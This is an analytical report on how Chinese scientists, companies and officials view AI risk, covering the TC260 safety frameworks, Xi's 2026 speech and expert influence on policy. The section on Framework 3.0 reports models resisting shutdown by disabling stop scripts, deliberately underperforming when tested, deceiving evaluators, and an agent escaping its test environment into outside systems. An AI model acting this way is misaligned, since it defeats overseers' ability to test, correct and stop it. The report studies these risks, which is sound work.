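One of Qian's examples is a system that the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described in September 2025. The system records how AI agents use tools and feeds those records back into training. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and presented it as work on agents. Her other example is MiniMax, which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

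Qian doesn't think these laboratories are hiding their aims. Automating programming and research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so its engineers don't need to adopt an American theory about where such automation leads. Another Chinese system, ASI-Evolve, fits this description. According to New Atlas, one of its developers told a Chinese news site that humans always supply the initial purpose and core ideas. He described the system as an efficient collaborator rather than a replacement for researchers.

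Suppose researchers in China and the United States each publish 100 papers on AI systems that help build better AI systems. If 10 of the Chinese papers and 50 of the American ones use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", a search for that phrase will make it look as if American researchers do five times as much of this work.

Searching for more terms creates the opposite problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover both models that revise their own answers and AI that conducts AI research, so telling them apart requires reading the papers.

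Keyword-based counts of safety papers could have the same problem, because a Chinese engineer might write about making agents "controllable" or "trustworthy" without mentioning alignment. Qian's argument also suggests that researchers who don't mention recursive self-improvement may still be interested in it. But it doesn't show that they share Western fears, because someone who sees self-improvement as ordinary engineering may not find it frightening.

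### Other reasons to work on safety

Safety work, like a signature, is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk if people without that concern would do it too. Regulation alone could explain many Chinese tests. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before launching certain AI services to the public. The assessments cover matters such as political values, discrimination and reliability, so an engineer can spend months on compliance without considering catastrophic risk.

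State bodies also decide what many other tests measure. The state-affiliated think tank CAICT invites companies to register for its safety evaluations, according to ChinAI. A good result can reassure customers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. CAICT has also tested for more serious dangers. It examined 15 coding models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. But those results reflect what a state institute wanted to measure, and the developers may have had different concerns.

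The conduct of Western companies is becoming harder to interpret for the same reason. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. A company that publishes one now may only be obeying the law, so its framework is weaker evidence of its own choices than one published in 2024.

Money and fashion influence academic research too. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report on threats from AI agents that a major Chinese standards body published in 2026. The same newsletter covered new Chinese papers on agent security. The researchers may have feared what agents could do or expected the subject to attract grants. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the universities also want foreign partners, and studying problems that Western colleagues care about is a good way to find them.

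Labenz heard that established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group were more likely to work on safety than start-ups racing to catch up. This pattern fits business incentives better than differences in belief. The large companies have businesses to protect and can afford the staff, and there is no obvious reason why their engineers would be more afraid of AI.

Some worried researchers also lack the money to act on their concern. Corvino, who co-wrote the 2024 student survey, said that independent safety researchers in China had "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. Foreign non-profits can't easily fill the gap, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and its bank account. Much of the early Western research on AI safety came from small groups with wealthy donors. A young Chinese researcher with the same fears would probably need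 a university post and would have to choose a subject the university supports.

A company engineer who wants to test for self-replication needs computing time that managers may prefer to spend on training, though those managers may still care about the risk. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies regard setting safety standards as the government's job and would consider it presumptuous to publish their own. If so, the absence of company frameworks reflects this view of the government's role more than a lack of concern.

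## How Chinese official texts describe AI risk

Chinese officials have published a series of texts on AI risk since October 2023. The earliest text gave loss of control one clause, but by September 2026 it was part of one of five guiding principles in a long technical framework. Sovereignty and equal access to AI have been prominent throughout the series, far more than in the joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. Scientists contributed to some of these texts, but state bodies issued them, so the texts are better evidence of the state's priorities than of what researchers believe.

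### From one clause to a principle

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes 11 proposals in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). One is mainly about national sovereignty, and two are about equality between countries, including "equal rights to develop and use AI". The initiative has one sentence on misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs. Social stability comes up mainly where the ministry opposes using AI to spread disinformation or disturb other countries' "social order".

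The ministry mentioned loss of control only briefly, in a proposal about testing. It wanted developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but didn't describe what might happen if they failed. Three months earlier, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had used more vivid language, telling the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", according to MIRI.

The more technical texts come from TC260, a committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. It released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to put the ministry's initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report by SESEC, a European standards office in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guided the work.

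*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes TC260's AI safety framework as the first in China with an explicit scenario for loss of control. TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking power. Such a system might then compete with humans for control. Most of this would be familiar to Western safety researchers, apart from the reference to self-awareness.

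In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it did these things. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in how China thinks about governance. China Daily reports that he saw the framework as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

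In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 of the framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's continued "unwavering focus" on controlling information. They treat the framework as an account of what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think about AI risk. Senior leaders might rank the same dangers quite differently.

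Other official texts from about that time were narrower. China's arms control white paper warned about combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but AI Safety in China notes that the paper didn't discuss how AI might help people make biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

### Xi's two terms

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's top leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his most substantial public speech on AI so far. The official English text, Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, is more than a thousand words long, and the main passage on risk is about a hundred. In it, Xi said countries should take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". About a quarter of the passage is an objection to "overstretching the national security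 concept", a complaint about American policy.

He spent much longer on industry, open-source AI and help for developing countries. He promised those countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars. Near the end he returned to the danger and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers this phrase the most interesting new element. She writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi had used the term *shikong* (loss of control) at a closed Politburo session in January, but he was referring to future technologies in general. The July speech is the first time he is known to have applied it specifically to AI.

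The official summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the words about human control but leaves out the sentence about preventing loss of control. The summary also omits many other sentences, so this is only weak evidence that officials thought the phrase unimportant.

Xi's other term, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险, *neisheng he yansheng fengxian*), is harder for English readers to recognise because translators render it differently. Reuters wrote "intrinsic and derivative", and ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Kimi and Xi* used "endogenous and derivative". The English contents page of TC260's latest framework uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for the same Chinese word.

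TC260 had been using this vocabulary before Xi's speech. In a television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 1.0 had concentrated on inherent and application risks, and that version 2.0 paid more attention to secondary ones, such as effects on jobs and ethics (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). The committee defines all three in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026):

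| Category | Source of the danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (内生) | Technical flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | False answers, bias, models that deceive evaluators |
| Application (应用) | The use of AI, including misuse | Cyberattacks, agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people |
| Secondary (衍生) | AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of society, possibly escape from human control |

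If Xi meant the terms as TC260 does, he was telling governments to take almost every problem with AI seriously, from false statements by chatbots to humans losing control of AI. His use of the terms is therefore poor evidence that he fears an AI takeover, but it does show that he, or whoever wrote the speech, knew the categories that China's technical advisers use.

Arcesati reads the term as one clue that Xi may be concerned about safety flaws in the design of models, and perhaps about systems that behave unpredictably. But she finds no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment in the Western sense. A system can behave unpredictably without having a mistaken goal. A leader who wants AI under control might worry that an AI agent's error will make a power grid fail, while a Western alignment researcher might worry that the agent will cut the power deliberately.

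The hosts of ChinaTalk were more sceptical. Aqib Zakaria suggested that the speech makes most sense if Chinese leaders see AI as a normal technology, like the internet, which should spread as widely as possible with good cybersecurity. On that view, promoting open-source models does not conflict with keeping AI safe. The two conflict only if a model might be too dangerous to release at all, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

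### The warning in Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" of learning, optimising and recursively improving itself. It called for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction would exceed human anticipation and control. Recursive self-improvement is also central to many Western scientists' fears about losing control of AI. However, the committee raised loss of control as a question and gave no probability or date.

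The new framework also includes reports of what models have already done. According to a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, some models had refused to shut down and had altered or disabled the scripts meant to stop them. Others had noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In some cases, a model trying to improve its test score had broken out of its isolated environment and into real outside systems. The last example matches a July incident in which, according to Thorbecke, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

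These examples partly answer the doubt Arcesati expressed two months earlier. TC260 wrote that insufficient safety alignment (安全对齐) during training can leave a model without a proper grasp of safety rules. It also warned that models might hide their abilities or deceive the people testing them, which is behaviour that Western alignment researchers study. But in a passage on training data, TC260 used "alignment" differently, warning that false or biased data can affect the alignment of a model's values and lead it to produce illegal content. In China illegal content can include political criticism, so the term covers censorship as well as the prevention of deception.

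The drafters of the framework therefore seem to understand alignment risk, though Arcesati was asking about China's leaders.

*Shikong* also has more than one meaning in the framework. In the principle on preventing loss of control, TC260 applied the word to AI agents that behave in ways nobody authorised. In a section on robots, it used the word for a single machine that malfunctions in a warehouse or on a production line and might set off a chain of accidents.

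The page counts also suggest that ordinary dangers take priority. In the Chinese version, the classification of risks runs to about 11 pages: roughly six on application risks, three on inherent risks and two on secondary risks. A separate nine-page appendix covers managing the risks of agents. Loss of control is relevant to several of these parts, but so are data leaks and faulty software.

In its general principles, TC260 described promoting AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same paragraph, said that China should help develop shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. It also called for timely measures against dangers to human survival. Selective quotation could therefore support either the claim that China puts growth first or the claim that it takes extinction seriously.

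The framework draws on Xi's speech. Its opening sentence is taken almost word for word from the Chinese text of the speech, which is printed with a translation as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026). The committee also promised to look for answers to the four "questions of the times" that Xi had posed. The framework's principle on loss of control copies his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The two texts are therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. However, the committee did add the "self-accelerating" sentence, which has no counterpart in Xi's speech.

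### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the jacquesthibs post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

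The *Qiushi* essay went further than the ministry's initiative, which mentioned human control but no consequence of losing it, and Xi's speech, which didn't mention survival. TC260 had mentioned human survival in September, but as one item in a list that began with the rights of the public. The essay also named a mechanism, an intelligence explosion, which many Chinese researchers reportedly doubted in 2025.

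Arcesati read the journal's July essay, published the day before Xi's speech, as expressing a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power. The two essays are compatible, since people who rely on AI for every decision would also find it harder to stop a system that misbehaved. But only the November essay expresses the fear most common in Western warnings about superintelligence.

Sheehan was comparing the essay with earlier texts of similar standing. His remark doesn't imply that the party now shares the views of Yao or Hinton.

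### Safety and sovereignty

Chinese officials usually discuss the dangers of AI together with fairness between countries. They argue that each state should choose how to govern AI on its own territory, because states have different laws, cultures and political systems, and that every state has an equal right to the technology's benefits. They also say that safety must not become a pretext for holding other countries back. In their view, a powerful country keeps others poor and dependent if it says AI is too dangerous for them to develop, or blocks chip sales in the name of security.

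Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security follows this reasoning. So does a document on AI agents that the CAC released around the time of the conference, which has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", according to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina. In July, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. DW reports that they included Russia, Brazil, 12 Asian countries and 10 African ones. A government with no advanced AI industry may see exclusion from the technology as a more immediate danger than superintelligence.

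TC260's Framework 3.0 lists, among the inherent safety risks of AI, countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut the global AI supply chain. The Foreign Ministry had objected to the same conduct in 2023. A Western safety researcher would probably call this a trade dispute, and some would argue that export controls make the world safer by slowing a dangerous race. Both sides can therefore say they want to reduce AI risk and still disagree about whether banning chip sales reduces or increases it.

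The sovereignty argument also limits which remedies Chinese officials can easily accept. The 2024 IDAIS statement from Beijing proposed international audits backed by the loss of market access. If the auditors came mostly from rich Western countries, this would closely resemble the exclusion that Chinese officials condemn. They could more readily accept a voluntary standard agreed at the UN.

China has reasons to use the argument selectively. Costigan thinks Beijing would be unlikely to support Taiwan's effort to build a language model with its own data and script, even though China often calls for respecting other cultures. She adds that China's claim to belong to the developing world becomes less plausible as its economic power grows. Arcesati noted in July that China might restrict access to some of its own open-source models, perhaps because of the dangers or to stop technology leaking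 abroad.

The grievance still has a factual basis. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and the Foreign Ministry objected well before American companies called for slower development in 2026.

### Who called the warnings "fearmongering"?

After the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Thorbecke reported that Beijing had dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering", but she didn't name an official, a ministry or a newspaper. The quotation therefore isn't evidence of what any particular Chinese official believes.

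Similar criticism has clearer sources. The state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Wen, the legal scholar, was asked on television about American executives who wanted a slowdown and called China's progress a threat to American security. 华侨网 reports that he called this argument one-sided and saw no necessary connection between China's AI progress and American national security. He didn't say whether advanced AI might be uncontrollable.

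Yet *Global Times* did not dismiss the Anthropic researchers' fears of extinction in the report that Cowhig translated. The newspaper's two articles don't contradict each other, since one was about a danger and the other about a remedy that would affect China. A person can believe the danger is real and still suspect a rival's motives for wanting that remedy.

On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. TC260 released its warning about self-acceleration the next day. The preface described a trend in AI generally, not only in American systems.

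The Chinese version of the framework contains the same warning as the English version, which Thorbecke thinks was clearly meant for Western readers. TC260 has published a new framework every September since 2024, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, says that this one was released at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The date can therefore be explained without the meeting between Xi and President Trump shortly afterwards, although China may have wanted to look responsible before it.

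State media did little to draw Chinese readers' attention to the warning. The official announcement doesn't mention self-acceleration, and neither does 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary from the state broadcaster. The summary quotes an official at a CAC data centre on contaminated training data, hidden weaknesses in open-source software and the protection of personal information. Another expert described China's use of supervised trials to give innovators room for error. A Chinese reader who saw only these reports would probably think of the framework as a set of rules for data protection and corporate responsibility.

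Chinese leaders have also criticised the AI race, although they reject American proposals to slow down. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding wanted countries to agree on rules through the UN. Chinese leaders and the American companies seem to disagree less about whether unrestrained competition is dangerous than about who would write the rules and who would have to stop.

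### Which texts carry authority?

A strongly worded text may have little force. These documents come from bodies with very different powers:

| Text | Issued by | Force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 speech | Xi Jinping | Political direction | Two short passages |
| Governance initiative | Foreign Ministry | Diplomatic position | One clause |
| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | Standards committee | Guidance | A scenario, later a principle and reported incidents |
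| November 2026 essay | *Qiushi* | Party theory | A possible threat to human survival |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Internet regulator and others | Official guidelines | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk |
| Revised cybersecurity law | Legislature | Binding | No new duties for AI developers |

Xi has more authority than anyone else on this list, but his speech was the least specific of the 2026 texts. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks such speeches confirm the party's general direction but do not tell the regulator what to do. Ministries and companies then have to work out how to apply them. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group still considers the speech significant, because leaders used to mention AI safety only at the end of their remarks, if at all.

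Wen explained that Framework 3.0 is not legally binding, but he expects it to have practical effects because regulators can judge companies against it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* makes a similar point about version 2.0. After issuing rules on generative AI, the CAC held back from new binding laws and kept its influence through the committee's annual updates. A framework is easy to revise when the technology changes, but companies can ignore it with less risk than they could a law.

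*Qiushi* shows which ideas the party is willing to publish under its own name. An essay there can show officials and scholars that a subject has become acceptable, but it doesn't require regulators to test models for self-replication or companies to delay a release.

China's binding rules have mostly dealt with dangers other than catastrophic risk. The revised cybersecurity law mentions AI, but *AI Safety in China* describes the revision as mainly a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers. China's 2026 ban on AI partners for minors addresses social harm. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk doesn't think regulators check new models for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. Zhang agreed that the written procedure doesn't cover these capabilities, but thought the CAC was probably in close enough contact with the laboratories to know what their models could do.

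The May 2026 guidelines on agents are more concrete than the frameworks. The regulator wanted developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These precautions would help against a misaligned agent, though a government worried only about fraud and data leaks might ask for the same ones. A standards body's report on agents that year also concentrated on near-term problems, such as unauthorised use of tools, but it included some measures for limiting agents' autonomy and intervening while they run.

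So far, the clearest warnings about human survival have appeared in non-binding texts. This may change, since the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation. A law requiring developers to test for deception or self-replication would be much stronger evidence of official concern than another essay, because it would impose costs on companies the government wants to succeed.

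### American and British officials

Chinese official texts should be compared with statements by Western governments, which don't always match the views of worried Western scientists. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 dealt with evaluating frontier models before release. But in September, according to a headline in The Straits Times, President Trump brushed off "AI doomsaying" to protect America's lead over China. Trump and Xi did agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The British government was much closer to the worried scientists. In a speech published by his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Xi had called for the same kind of control in July, and TC260 had raised the possibility of such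 self-improvement in September. On loss of control, China's official language in late 2026 was therefore closer to Britain's than Trump's was.

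## Whether elite statements lead, follow or stand apart from scientists and officials

By late 2026, Chinese official texts included several fears that Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and a few other elite scientists had voiced years earlier. The scientists may have persuaded the officials, or the officials may have let the scientists say what suited the state. These scientists may also belong to a small international circle whose opinions are little guide to what their colleagues think.

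### Persuasion, permission and a small circle

The argument that elite scientists persuade officials applies Haas's account of expert influence to China, where senior academics fill the advisory bodies. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that Gao Wen was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies. If the argument is right, officials should change their language after the scientists speak, adopt the scientists' distinctive terms, and do so first in the bodies the scientists advise.

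Official permission could shape what scientists say even if the state doesn't write their speeches, because a professor who wants to keep advising the government can work out what it will tolerate. The authorities can also influence who meets foreigners. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes directives telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and says that some DeepSeek employees had reportedly handed in their passports. If permission explains the scientists' warnings, the warnings should become more common after officials encourage them, and soften or stop when officials object.

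The small-circle account holds that the Chinese scientists who sign the statements don't represent their colleagues. Yao spent thirty years at American universities, and the same few Chinese names recur on most of the statements. These signatories may have more in common with Yoshua Bengio than with an engineer at Alibaba. If so, surveys and laboratory practice should look quite different from the statements. This account could be true even if the signatories also persuade officials, because a few professors might convince a ministry without convincing their own students.

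### The sequence since 2020

| Date | Scientists and other experts | Officials | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Yao raises AI safety in talks; Gao co-writes a paper on recursive self-improvement | A science ministry committee calls for AI "always under human control" | |
| November 2022 to mid-2023 | Chinese scientists sign the pause letter and the extinction statement | Rules on generative AI, mainly about content | ChatGPT |
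| October–November 2023 | First IDAIS statement | Global AI Governance Initiative; China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | |
| June–July 2024 | Experts in Beijing favour a Chinese safety institute; Yao warns of extinction | Third Plenum calls for AI safety oversight | |
| January–April 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | Politburo session warns of "unprecedented risks" | DeepSeek-R1 |
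| September–October 2025 | Red Lines appeal; superintelligence statement | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | |
| April–November 2026 | IDAIS statement in London | Xi's speech, Framework 3.0, *Qiushi* essay | Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 |

The Third Plenum is a party meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. Its July 2024 decision called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. Sheehan notes that the clause appears in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity, while a separate section covers online content. He infers that party leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. An article in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, came closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research on "frontier safety technology".

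A few weeks before the plenum, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The speech probably did not prompt the clause, since the party had presumably drafted most of such an important document by then. But it shows that a scientist could warn of extinction at a major conference in China before the leadership had endorsed AI safety so prominently.

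A strict version of the permission explanation fits this sequence badly. Yao raised the subject before the earliest official text in the table, and in October 2025 he and Ya-Qin Zhang supported a conditional ban on superintelligence, which none of the official texts proposes. But the leadership may not yet have settled on a view, which is when Logogram expects experts to speak freely. A looser version, in which officials tolerate whatever they find useful, fits almost any statement that goes unpunished.

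### Why order in time does not prove influence

Scientists have issued so many warnings that nearly every official text follows one. Between March 2023 and April 2026, Chinese scientists signed or co-wrote at least ten: four open statements, five IDAIS statements and the article in *Science*. About 90 percent of the days from March 2023 to October 2026 fall within six months after one of these warnings. An official text published on a random day in that period would therefore probably follow a warning that closely, even if no official had read any of them.

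Scientists and officials may also have reacted to the same events. ChatGPT set off a surge of safety discussion among Chinese experts in 2023, and officials could see the technology for themselves. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making, so China had reason to attend the Bletchley summit and sign its declaration whether or not its leaders worried about catastrophe.

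Tracing words is more informative than comparing dates. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) breaks finished rules into their terms and requirements, then looks for where each first appeared. This worked for "algorithmic recommendation" because the phrase was unusual enough for Sheehan to find its early uses in state media.

The phrase "always under human control" is the best evidence that experts persuaded officials. A committee chaired by Xue Lan used it in September 2021, the Foreign Ministry used nearly the same words in 2023, and so did Xi in 2026. The committee used the phrase 18 months before the pause letter, so it can't have come from the open statements. If experts did supply it, they did so as government advisers. The phrase is also ordinary, and leaders had already been calling for "controllable" AI for years.

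The Politburo probably took its warning language for AI from the state's own vocabulary for disasters and epidemics, although it looks like another borrowing from scientists. The Third Plenum decision used "monitoring, early warning" for biosafety two months before IDAIS participants proposed early-warning thresholds in Venice in September 2024. Seven months after the Venice meeting, the Politburo called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and Xi repeated the list in July 2026.

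The term "recursive self-improvement" in Framework 3.0 is too technical to be a coincidence, but the drafters could have found it in Gao's 2021 paper, in American companies' publications or in Chinese engineers' work. Shared terms also don't prove shared ideas, and China Media Project disputes that Chinese and Western views of safety are converging.

### How expert ideas enter Chinese policy

Sheehan describes Chinese policymaking as a funnel with four layers: real-world conditions, the ideology of Xi and the party, a "world of ideas", and the bureaucracies that write the rules. Academics, journalists and company researchers argue in the world of ideas. They supply proposals but don't dictate the outcome, and a proposal may move between layers several times.

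In 2020, for example, a magazine article drawing on research by Chinese sociologists described how algorithms pushed delivery workers to risk their safety. The public was outraged, and within a year regulators had added protections for these workers to their rules on recommendation algorithms. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more sinister-sounding "deepfakes".

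Experts also helped weaken a rule in 2023. The internet regulator's draft on generative AI required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Singer and Sheehan report that scholars discussed the draft and published proposed changes while companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released three months later, reflected many of their suggestions.

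In these cases, however, the experts were not asking the state to slow its own technology. The rules on algorithms began with Party worries about online content, and the government softened the draft on generative AI when it wanted faster growth. Asking for limits on Chinese developers is harder, and scientists have not yet won a comparable binding rule on catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs doubts that the lively academic debate about AI governance has had much recent effect on policy.

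Experts can influence non-binding texts more directly. Sheehan and Singer found research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of Framework 2.0. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The experts who worked on it could include their concerns as long as the regulator didn't object. Their influence over the text doesn't show that they changed the mind of anyone senior.

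### What CnAISDA provides

CnAISDA gives these experts a lasting platform. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. It describes CnAISDA as a network of universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. The network represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members test AI models, but the network doesn't appear to do so itself.

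Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, is its public advocate, although its website doesn't mention her. She presented it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In a newspaper article about the launch, she disagreed with Bengio over open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her position suits China's developers, many of whom release open models.

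Yao brings scientific authority, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Xue has access to government as an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also led the drafting of a July 2024 paper that called AI safety a global public good, two months before the IDAIS participants in Venice used the phrase. Ideas have therefore moved from Chinese experts into joint statements as well as the other way.

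The network's origins give some support to the persuasion explanation. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, a month before the Third Plenum, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about China creating one too. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and that September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a Chinese network.

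The experts eventually obtained CnAISDA, which also suited the state because it gives China a place in international discussions without imposing safety requirements on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's leaders are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed the network mainly to take part in global governance.

Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how the network relates to the government. Fu said it had government support but did not say which department provided it. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. They found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The name is also ambiguous, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in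 Chinese. Without knowing who approved the network and why, outsiders can't tell whether a ministry accepted the scientists' fears or simply wanted representation abroad.

CnAISDA's founders seem to have influenced the content of its launch document. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's document, by contrast, calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version asks for early warning but omits the thresholds, which would have been more demanding.

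### When officials objected

Whether elite statements depend on official permission is easier to test when officials oppose an idea. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Guo's comment is evidently the remark that Thorbecke attributed only to Beijing.

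Chinese experts soon made similar criticisms in the state newspaper *Global Times*. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), they argued that Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed one shared the aim of containing China. We would expect this if experts spoke with official permission, but it could also reflect which experts the newspaper chose to quote.

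*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports a wider range of opinion. Many people in Chinese technology and policy circles doubted Amodei's motives or thought his plan unworkable, but did not reject a slowdown in principle. In conversation, some influential policy figures expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down. They were apparently franker than most people are in public, which is also consistent with the idea that public statements depend on official permission.

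Chinese officials objected only after Amodei combined the proposal to slow AI development with an attack on the Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already said in June and July that development might have to slow. Mainstream Chinese media covered some of these statements, and officials didn't respond. Chinese scientists may therefore have more freedom to discuss slowing AI than the word "fear-mongering" suggests, provided they don't endorse export controls.

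### Did better Chinese models change officials' minds?

In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu explains the change by saying that officials thought rules for applications were sufficient until Chinese models approached the frontier, and that leaders now also want to reassure foreign audiences. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

Singer and Sheehan find a similar pattern since 2017. China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. They imposed strict rules on technology companies from 2020, then loosened control after ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind. DeepSeek-R1 restored their confidence in January 2025, although a weak economy still gave them a reason not to burden companies.

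But the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Third Plenum decision and Framework 1.0 all date from the period when leaders thought China was behind, so confidence in Chinese models can't explain why official concern began. It could explain why Xi spoke about loss of control so prominently in 2026. Persuasion by scientists could explain the early concern, but it doesn't easily explain the timing of Xi's remarks, because Yao had been warning about AI for roughly six years by then. The scientists may have supplied the arguments, and technical progress may have given leaders a reason to use them.

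American models may have influenced Chinese officials as much as Chinese models did. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026, a week after Anthropic first released its Fable model, a vice minister promised stronger prevention of AI risks. One contributor also observes that everyone with the expertise to brief the government has a stake in the AI race. If experts do persuade officials, some are probably persuading them to develop AI faster.

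Several kinds of evidence could separate Lu's explanation from persuasion:

- **A setback:** If Chinese models fell far behind again, Lu's explanation implies that officials would lose interest in loss of control. Officials whom scientists had convinced should stay worried, because American models could still escape control.
- **The kind of danger:** Officials reacting to Chinese models should begin with dangers those models already pose, such as cyberattacks. TC260 described self-replicating, power-seeking AI in September 2024, before DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that ideas mattered too.
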